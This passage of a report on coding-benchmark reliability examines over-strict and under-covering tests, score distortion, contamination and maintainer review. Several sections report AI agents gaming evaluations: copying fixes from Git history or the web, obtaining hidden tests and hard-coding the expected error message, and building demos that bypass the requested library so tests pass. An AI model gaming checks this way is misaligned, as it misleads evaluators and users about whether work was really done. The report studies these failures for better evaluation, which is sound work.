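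Not all of these tasks reject correct work, because the 30 percent also includes tasks whose tests check too little. The engineers chose that fault more often than any other for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review chose it for 4.1 percent. Subtracting those shares leaves 24.7 percent for the engineers and 23.3 percent for the agent review, so the two reviews' totals are much closer for tasks with over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. These figures are rough because a task can have several faults. Both reviews may also have missed some faults, because the 445 tasks that the filter passed received no closer review.

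OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it develops models that these benchmarks rank. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't fully check its work. Independent counts are therefore valuable, although each defines a fault differently.

| Source | Tasks examined | What counted as a fault | Share |
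|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Serious faults in the tests or the description | 59.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | The pull request and the issue don't match | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | Two AI models agree that the tests would reject a reasonable fix | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Any serious fault, including tests that check too little | 27.4% or 34.1% |
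| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | Two AI models agree that the tests would reject a reasonable fix | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | 731 in SWE-Bench Pro | A missing or contradictory requirement that led to a repair or removal | 21% |

Estimates of false rejection in SWE-Bench Pro range from about a fifth to about a third. The high figure, from Aggarwal and Hu, is the least certain because they had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair on which to measure false alarms. For SWE-bench Verified, a share of around a fifth is plausible.

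Most of these counts rest on someone's judgement that a correct solution could fail. Rerunning real patches shows whether such solutions exist. Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests they considered over-strict and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61 percent then passed. The share of correct patches is at most that high, because looser tests also let some wrong patches through. When they applied the same procedure to tests that neither model had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, repairing the tests of 63 tasks raised the pass rate for an unchanged set of patches by 38.1 percentage points.

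### The case for leaving requirements unstated

A serious argument against putting every requirement in the prompt is that engineers are expected to meet some requirements without being told. Suppose a client asks for a small version of Git, the program that records versions of a project's files, but doesn't mention that it must leave files outside the project's folder alone. A competent engineer would build in that protection anyway, and a client who lost other files would not accept the excuse that they hadn't asked for it.

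Real requests are full of such gaps, and filling them is part of an engineer's job. A benchmark that spells out every precaution tests how well a model follows instructions, so its scores may overstate how useful the model would be to people who write ordinary requests. But if neither the prompt nor the tests cover a precaution, dangerous code can pass.

Detailed prompts can give away part of the solution or the tests, as Dan and colleagues found in 22 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Some of these prompts described the reference solution file by file. One, from the encrypted email service Tutanota, specified which error-handling block to update and in which function. The researchers rewrote it to specify only which error the application should report when decryption fails, so the model has to find the right place in the code itself.

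The argument is a much weaker defence of the tests described above. An engineer could not infer the name `get_annotation` or the number 20250126 from experience. Working engineers can also ask questions before they start, and a reviewer who wants another name or a different warning will request the change. The scikit-learn developers settled on their warning through this kind of discussion. A model graded by a hidden test has no such discussion and gets only one attempt.

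Some benchmarks deliberately give models incomplete requests to measure how they handle them. *SLR-Eval* (2026) describes two, Ambig-SWE and Clarify-CodeBench, that withhold details and let the model question a simulated user. A third, SWE-RPG, tests whether models can recover implicit requirements. The SymPy task was incomplete by accident, because a script paired one issue with a pull request that addressed three.

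### Where a fair inference ends

Aggarwal and Hu use a thought experiment to judge whether tests are fair. Several competent developers know the repository and have read the prompt, but have seen neither the tests nor the reference solution. Each writes a correct fix. The tests are fair if every one of those fixes would pass. They need not accept contrived solutions or patches that repair only the exact example in the bug report.

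Aggarwal and Hu rate tests on a scale from 1 to 4. At 1, the tests check what the prompt describes, and at 2 they add only what a careful reader would infer. If an issue reports that a function rounds 2.5 down to 2, a test at level 2 may also check that it rounds −2.5 to −3. At 3, the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as the exact text of an error message. At 4, they check how the programmer wrote the fix. The boundary between fair and unfair tests lies between 2 and 3.

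The repository counts as part of the information a programmer has. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark whose reviewers ask whether any reasonable fix would pass, gives an example from NumPy, a numerical computing library. A test expects the function `putmask` to raise a particular type of error when someone tries to change a read-only array. The closely related function `put` already raises that error, so a programmer has good reason to choose it. By contrast, the reviewers object to a test that expects code to turn the version number 2.18.1 into the pair (2, 18), because (2, 18, 1) would be just as correct.

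*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds tests for patches that have already passed a benchmark. To decide which unstated requirements those tests may enforce, it uses real submissions instead of imagined developers. It counts an implied requirement as part of the task unless more than half of the models skip it, in which case it attributes the omission to the prompt.

This rule is easy to apply, but it can err in both directions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise a requirement and still leave it out, because its instructions call for minimal changes or its training never rewarded untested behaviour. Several models may also misread a prompt in the same way. Conversely, models may meet a requirement because they remember it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on a Django task, recalled the `edit_only` parameter from a later version of Django. The tests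 required that parameter, but the prompt didn't clearly ask for it.

It therefore makes more sense to ask for reasons than to count models. A hidden test can fairly enforce an unstated requirement if the prompt, the repository or ordinary professional practice gives a good reason to reject the alternatives. If the only objection to an alternative is that the reference solution does something else, solvers have to guess what the test requires. By this standard, protecting files outside the Git project is a fair requirement, because the alternative can destroy a user's data. Requiring support for composite moduli in SymPy is unfair, because a function without it still fully resolves the reported problem.

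Even a fair requirement needs a test that accepts different ways of meeting it. For the Git program, the test could try to add a file from outside the project, then check that the file is unchanged and absent from the project's history. The program could then pass whether it stops with an error, prints a warning or silently skips the file. A test that required one particular error message would again reject correct solutions.

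Some cases will remain in dispute. The two AI models that Aggarwal and Hu used as judges differed by at least two points on 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, although access to the repository, which neither had, might have settled some of these disagreements. The simplest remedy for such tasks is often to add a sentence to the prompt. The engineers who worked with Dan and colleagues followed the rule that the prompt must describe any new behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference solution implements it. In one task, the tests expected a program to report an application as "Sample", but the instructions led some agents to report "Sample.app". The engineers repaired the task by adding a statement that the program removes the suffix. The team made 119 repairs for missing requirements, most of them similar short additions. It discarded another 22 tasks with missing requirements,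 generally because the tests checked how the reference solution was written and a complete prompt would have given the solution away.

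## What strict grading does to scores, rankings and trends

Over-strict tests lower a benchmark's scores by an amount that depends on how much wrong work the same tests accept and on whether they treat all models alike. The earlier formula for the reported pass rate, s, helps separate these effects.

With c as the share of submissions that are really correct, r as the share of correct work rejected and a as the share of wrong work accepted,

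s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − r − a).

The second form shows that scores range from a, for a model that never writes a correct solution, to 1 − r, for a model that always does. Each real gain of one point raises the score by only 1 − r − a points.

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of its tasks, and the tests reject 16 percent of correct work and accept 5 percent of wrong work. The model would score 76.1 percent, with 75.6 points from correct work and 0.5 from wrong work. SWE-bench Verified would have roughly this rejection rate if the tests for the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty rejected every correct solution and the tests for the other 418 rejected none.

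In this example, about 60 percent of the failed submissions are correct. For a weaker model that solves half its tasks, the same tests would give a figure of only about 14 percent, because that model makes more real mistakes. A benchmark can therefore work well for years and then become misleading as models improve, even if the tests stay the same.

The errors also narrow the measured gap between models. If r and a are the same for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − a. With the rates above, a true lead of ten points appears as a lead of 7.9.

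Datacurve, a start-up that promotes its own benchmark as a better alternative, tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests misjudge a patch. It drew 30 tasks at random from the benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the tests rejected 24 percent of correct patches and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones. At those rates, a ten-point lead in true success rate would appear as a lead of less than seven points in the scores.

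The same article reports that about a third of verdicts were wrong, which is too high for these values of r and a. The overall share is a weighted average of the two, so it would have to lie between 8.5 and 24 percent. A third is roughly their sum, which would be the correct total if both figures were shares of all the runs reviewed. In that case, the average score would be 15.5 points too low. False rejection is the larger problem on either reading.

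### How a ranking can change

If r and a are the same for every model, the scores shrink together and the order stays the same. Unequal rates can reverse the order. For example, if a = 0, a model that solves 90 percent of tasks but has a quarter of its correct work rejected scores 67.5 percent. A model that solves 80 percent and has a twentieth of its correct work rejected ranks higher, with 76 percent.

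Models' rejection rates can differ for reasons unrelated to skill. If two models write equally good code, one may be rejected less often because it happens to choose names and error messages much as a project's maintainers do.

Aggarwal and Hu applied relaxed tests to failed patches from the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Counting every patch that passed would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission. An agent called JoyCode would rise from 373 solved tasks to 406, while GPT-5.2, running in a very simple agent program, would rise from 359 to 419 and move ahead of it. Twenty-eight of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. These gains are upper limits, since the relaxed tests also pass some wrong patches, and the ranks change easily because only 43 tasks separate first place from thirtieth.

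Stricter tests also change the rankings. *SWE-ABS* added tests that lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by 14.6 points on average and changed all 30 ranks. The agent TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which appears in both studies, rose from third to first when Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests. It fell from first to fifth when *SWE-ABS* tightened them, and its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier and milder correction, changed 11 of 45 ranks on SWE-bench Verified and turned a 0.8-point lead at the top into a tie. A lead of a point or two on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that one agent is better than another.

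### Why repeated runs don't help

Laboratories often run a benchmark several times and average the results to reduce the effect of luck, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging doesn't correct for an unfair test, which rejects the same kind of correct solution every time.

If a model picks the function name that the test requires in one attempt out of ten, its average on that task will stay near 10 percent over many attempts, however good its code is. A score of 76.1 percent on 500 tasks has a sampling error of about two points, but the true success rate in the example above was 90 percent, about 14 points higher. More runs would make the score more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate. All 30 leading submissions failed the Pylint task about the data folder, and there is little reason to think that 30 more would have done better.

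Some researchers instead count a task as solved if any of several attempts passes. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing the name, ten independent attempts give it a 65 percent chance of passing at least once, so its score rises because it gets more guesses.

### When every check must pass

Even fair tests can distort a trend if a submission has to pass all of them. Suppose a task has 20 tests, and a model has the same independent chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing the task is its chance of passing one test, raised to the twentieth power.

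| Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the last two rows, the model improves by four points on the individual checks but by 46 on the task. Someone who saw only the second column would conclude that the model had been nearly useless for a long time and then suddenly learned to do the work.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about language models in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's chance p of correctly predicting a single token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) rises smoothly with its size. If all L tokens in an answer must be right, the success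 rate is about p to the power L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply as models grow.

Schaeffer and colleagues graded arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family in two ways. Under exact match, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed incapable of the sums got a few right. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two measures, exact match and a right-or-wrong mark for multiple choice.

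Later work suggests limits to this explanation. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tracked their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct answer, which has no pass mark, started to rise at about the same point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that separate training runs on addition fell into two distinct groups, even under a continuous measure of error.

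Only some jumps in scores come from the grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible and checking whether the jump remains. For an engineering benchmark, this would mean publishing the share of checks passed next to the share of tasks solved.

The twentieth-power calculation, however, assumes that the checks pass or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that this assumption is not true for tokens, and it is further from true for software tests. In the Pylint type-hint task, a single missing function stops every test in the file from running. If 20 checks always pass or fail together, a model with a 95 percent chance of passing each check has a 95 percent chance of passing the task. If the checks form four independent groups of five, and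 those in each group always pass or fail together, the chance is 81 percent.

Pass-to-pass tests also differ from the rest because a small patch may not affect them at all. Aggarwal and Hu found that 90 percent of failed patches broke none of these tests on tasks that both of their AI judges flagged as over-strict, compared with 51 percent on tasks that neither judge flagged. A task with 52 tests may therefore give a patch only two or three separate chances to fail. The risk of failing depends on how many separate things the patch has to get right, including any arbitrary names or messages it has to match.

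### SWE-bench Verified: passing tests that looked impossible

Some of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are solvable. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Solving all 418 of the other tasks would give a score of only 83.6 percent, so it must also have solved at least about 51 of the 82.

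A faulty test rarely blocks every correct solution, because a model may make the same choice as the reference solution by convention or by chance. The 30 leading submissions studied by Aggarwal and Hu solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks, compared with 88 percent of the others. In four tasks that nearly all of them solved, the tests required one arbitrary choice, such as a particular order for a list, and most agents happened to make it.

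The choice may also appear in a model's training data. Such contamination is hard to avoid here because the projects, their discussions and their fixes have been public for years. The Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter shows how it helps a model. GPT-5.2 wrote that `edit_only` had probably arrived in Django 4.1 or 4.2, noted that the code was a development version of 4.1, and decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer who had never read the release notes could have solved the same problem and still failed the tests.

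OpenAI then looked for such knowledge more widely. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, with a second model checking that GPT-5 didn't give the answers away. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that the repair added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a repair from little more than the task's ID. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the solutions, but they were selected, so they don't show how many.

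*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models with only a task's ID and small pieces of the issue, without access to the code, and found clear signs of leakage in more than 65 percent of the tasks for every model. That share includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which it could also have done by guessing well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53 percent elsewhere. The stronger evidence in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* is that every model could recall details of the actual patch or its tests for more than 18 percent of the tasks.

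Anthropic, however, filtered out tasks on which its models' patches looked memorised. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that pass rates stayed stable however strict the filter was, and that Mythos Preview always led. This makes it unlikely that copying whole patches from memory explains the model's score. It is weaker evidence about cases like `edit_only`, where the model recalls one name and writes the rest itself, because the resulting patch may look quite unlike the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark whose developers compared passing patches with the reference solutions, also notes that low similarity doesn't rule out memorisation.

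### SWE-Bench Pro: scores that rose past the broken tasks

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, although OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If models couldn't solve any of the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70 percent.

Some of the broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which make a pass easier. If those tasks are excluded, the two reviews found other faults in 23 to 25 percent of tasks, which raises the limit to between 75 and 77 percent. Even these faults don't make every submission fail. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, every agent configuration they tried had failed the same 18, but at least one had passed each of the other nine.

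Many agents also found the solution and copied it. The early versions of the benchmark gave each agent the project's full Git history, including the later change that fixed the problem, and often allowed internet access. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix from the history in more than 12 percent of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, and that these runs made up about 25 percent of passes for Opus 4.6 and about 18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

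*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a larger check in which an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved the repair in 63 percent of its successful runs, mostly from the public web. In a separate case, an agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

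Jain then removed the Git history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor reported the largest drop for its own product, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

The score fell by much less than the amount of copying would suggest. If 63 percent of the successes behind the 87.1 percent score involved a retrieved repair, they contributed about 55 points, but closing the sources lowered the score by only 14. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided. This may also be why Opus 4.6 lost so little in Jain's test despite copying in Datacurve's. Dan and colleagues found a similar loss for a frontier model that had copied reference solutions on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them,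 and the 114 it lost make up 15.6 percent of the benchmark.

Copying can reverse a ranking, as unequal rejection rates can. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0. After Jain closed off the history and the web, GPT-5.4 scored 75.2 percent and Composer 2.5 scored 71.6.

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied solutions, and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index. With DeepSWE in the index, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The current index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding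 Agent Index Methodology*, uses neither benchmark.

Most of the rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores still seems real. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hid the Git history, blocked GitHub and ran every model in the same basic agent program. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 percent, both more than double the 23.3 percent at the start. The 73.0 percent that Opus 4.8 Max reached without the history or the web is higher still, and just below the maximum of 75 to 77 percent that the broken tasks would allow.

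Scores rose further once the tasks were fair. With network access limited to the model itself, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept. All the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18 repaired tasks that every configuration had failed before. Some of the repairs could still be memorised, because they were public before the developers trained the models.

### Why strict tests reward memory

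Knowing the reference solution helps a model most on tasks with unfair tests. If passing requires a name that the prompt doesn't state, skill alone isn't enough, and a model that remembers or looks up the name has a large advantage. Memory adds little when the test is fair, because a capable model can pass without having seen the solution. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to succeed because they had information the prompt left out.

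Suppose two models both solve 90 percent of tasks, with r at 16 percent and a at 5 percent, but one has memorized enough names, messages and formats to halve its rejection rate. Under the formula, that model scores 83.3 percent and the other 76.1. It would look seven points better at engineering, but most of that lead would disappear if the benchmark's developers added the missing details to the prompts.

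## When tests accept work that is wrong or unusable

Loosening the tests, or adding the missing details to the prompts, would correct only false rejections. The same tests also pass work that a maintainer would refuse, which makes models look more capable than they are. Tests check a limited number of cases, so a submission can pass them all and still be wrong in a case they don't cover. A program can also behave correctly but be badly documented, hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the project, and ordinary tests don't measure any of that. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro looked for low-coverage tests but had no category for code quality.

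### Behaviour that no test covers

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran every available test file in each repository. After excluding unreliable tests and failures that concerned only coding conventions, they found that 7.8 percent of the patches failed tests that the reference solution passes. Removing these patches lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

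One of them was for a Django task about storing session data in an older format. The agent's patch wrote data that Django's existing decoder for that format couldn't read. Django already had a test that exposes the problem, but it was in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run for this task.

A project's full set of tests also misses errors. PatchDiff, a tool built to find more of them, gives a language model both the submitted patch and the reference solution and has it write a test that one passes and the other fails. It found such a test for 29.6 percent of the patches. In a SymPy task, for example, a user reported that creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation off crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This stops the crash and passes the hidden tests, but it also lets SymPy create points whose coordinates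 really are imaginary.

A patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four certainly correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. From this sample, they estimated that about 11 percent of all passing patches are wrong and that the agents' scores are about six points too high. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct, so the true figure could well be higher, as the results of *SWE-ABS* also suggest.

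### Features that fail in combination

Coverage becomes a bigger problem when an agent builds a whole program. In May 2026, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a simple data format's parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. It can run these tests and revise its program repeatedly. A second, hidden set of tests combines the same features as a real user would. The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates.

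In the database task, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. One agent wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of the available columns, so its program couldn't group rows by a column that came from a join. The program passed all the visible tests and 35 percent of the held-out ones. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so the second figure is imprecise, but the program clearly fails at ordinary database work.

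Agents reached nearly perfect visible scores in most settings, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The worst gaps grew with task size. The 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor guide to any single task.

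Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. That label is too broad for much of what they found, because deliberate gaming of the visible tests was rare and far more failures came from unusual inputs or features that didn't work together. An agent that tried honestly but couldn't design a large program would show the same gap. The visible tests pass a broken program in either case, but the remedy differs. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on a compiler task.

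Human supervision doesn't remove the problem if the supervisors rely on the same tests. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passes an established suite of more than 900 C programs that guided its development. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. In almost all the additional failures, it accepted an invalid program that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The established suite checks only that valid programs work, so it couldn't have revealed this fault.

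### Working code that maintainers would not merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared tests with manual review on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic agent program, passed all of the original developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

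Only one of the four passing submissions had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other problems, such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable.

Tests of a program's output can't detect some of these faults. In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's code sets a count to the number of breaks in the text plus one, then checks whether the count is zero, which can never happen. The check does no harm when the program runs, but everyone who maintains the code has to work out what it's for.

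Four passing submissions are too few to reliably estimate how often passing work is mergeable. Even if half of all such submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. In addition, METR's own staff made the judgements, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR's study of March 2026 is stronger on both counts. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68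 before comparing it with the test score.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, or four in ten of those that passed. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others because they worked but fell short of the project's standards.

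The choice of grader greatly affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model can complete it 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when passing the tests counted as success, and about eight minutes when maintainers judged the work. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

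The gap doesn't necessarily show a limit on what the models could do, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally accompany a pull request. They may have recognised some of the human patches, in which case the 68 percent is too high and the adjusted gap too large. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for just one of 27 issues. METR didn't choose these patches at random, so they are weak evidence that the tests rarely reject valid work.

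A maintainer's approval covers more than a test suite does, but maintainers also accept flawed patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged agent fixes for slow code. Only 18 of 30 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and in 17 of 28 cases the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found duplicated and overly complex code in merged fixes.

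Evidence about newer models is more limited. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an older DeepSeek model with a newer one, on issues that both models in each pair had solved. The newer models solved more issues overall, but automatic checks found no consistent improvement in the security or maintainability of their patches. One of the two tools used for these checks found no difference between most pairs of patches, so it may miss much of what a maintainer would notice.

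By November 2026, METR researchers were reporting rapid progress, as the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) indicates. Progress still lagged on work that a program can't check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

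### What agents build when they can run the tests

SWE-bench hides its tests, but agents at work can often run a project's tests as they go. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, studies how this access changes what agents deliver. The researchers asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for Angular, a web application framework. A set of 222 tests checks behaviour such as sorting and resizing columns. Since a library does nothing until an application uses it, the tests run on a demo application that should get its behaviour from the library.

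In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. One agent never ran the tests and scored 161. The other 11 runs scored 221 or 222.

In seven of those 11, the demo handled at least one of four main functions with its own code, and the library's version was unused or missing. One run produced no library. To confirm that demos were bypassing the library, the researchers disabled parts of the library code. All 29 tests of column resizing still passed in one run, but 12 of them failed in another run where the demo did use the library.

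These seven near-perfect scores are false acceptances, because the instructions asked for reusable parts and ruled out a single large demo. The tests correctly measured how the table behaved, but not which code produced that behaviour. The six runs without access had no demo to test, so the researchers wrote a small application around each library and ran the tests on that. Doing the same for every run would have tested the libraries themselves.

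GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six. Claude wrote at least ten test files of its own in each run without access to the tests, and none in any run with access. The study covered 18 runs on a single task, so it shows that access to tests can have this effect, but not how common it is.

### Trading one error for the other

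Making tests stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If SWE-bench Verified rejected every patch that PatchDiff could distinguish from the reference solution, the three agents' scores would fall by 17 points on average, but Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that clearly wrong patches inflate the scores by only about six points. Most of the other rejected patches would be ones that nobody can judge correct or incorrect from the issue. Loosening a test can make it accept bad work, as the relaxed Pylint test would have accepted an unsuitable folder.

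Better tests can reduce both errors at once. In *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks, an AI agent reviews each check in a test and replaces any restriction that the task doesn't support. For example, a test may require a certain type of error if the task does, but accept any wording of the error message. Such tests still can't assess documentation or readability, which need a reviewer, perhaps one working from a rubric.

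Whether the remaining false rejections or false acceptances matter more depends on how the results will be used. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to decide how to release models, including under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. When an evaluation is meant to detect a dangerous ability, false rejection is the more serious error, because it makes a capable model look harmless. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can do half of a set of tasks, and a new model can actually do 55 percent. If the tests reject 20 percent of correct work and accept 5 percent of wrong work, the model scores 46 percent and avoids the safeguards. If false acceptances instead pushed a weaker model over the threshold, the company would take unnecessary precautions, which it could later remove.

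The quality problems that METR's maintainers objected to also matter less here. An attacker doesn't need good documentation or tidy formatting, so code that no maintainer would merge can still do harm.

Avoiding false acceptances becomes the priority when safety depends on the model doing a job well. If a company relies on a model to repair security flaws and a test accepts a failed repair, the flaw stays open while the company believes it is fixed.

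Buyers should also usually worry more about false acceptance than false rejection, since someone has to find and repair the bad work. False rejection might cause a buyer to overlook a good product, but a trial on the buyer's own code can correct that. At the rates in METR's 2026 study, maintainers would have sent back about six in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with about three in ten human-written patches.

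A patch that needs repair can still be worth having. In its 2025 study, METR estimated that repairing a passing submission would take about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. The estimates were rough and left out the time needed to review the patch and find its faults. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. A buyer would therefore learn more by timing its own staff as they review and repair a model's work than by comparing pass rates.

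## Testing behaviour instead of matching one implementation

Yao and colleagues use three sets of behaviour to help define a fair test. T is what the tests check, P is what the prompt requires, directly or by implication, and G is everything the reference solution does. In a sound task, T lies inside P, and P lies inside G because the reference solution meets every requirement and also makes choices the prompt leaves open. An over-strict test, such as the Pylint one that imports `get_annotation`, checks something in G but outside P, while a low-coverage test leaves much of P unchecked.

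A behavioural check should cover as much of P as possible and nothing outside it. Whoever writes the check has to decide what makes a result correct and accept every result that meets that standard. Depending on the task, the standard may be a mathematical condition, an existing program, a physical specification or a recording of a real system.

### Checking an answer instead of comparing it

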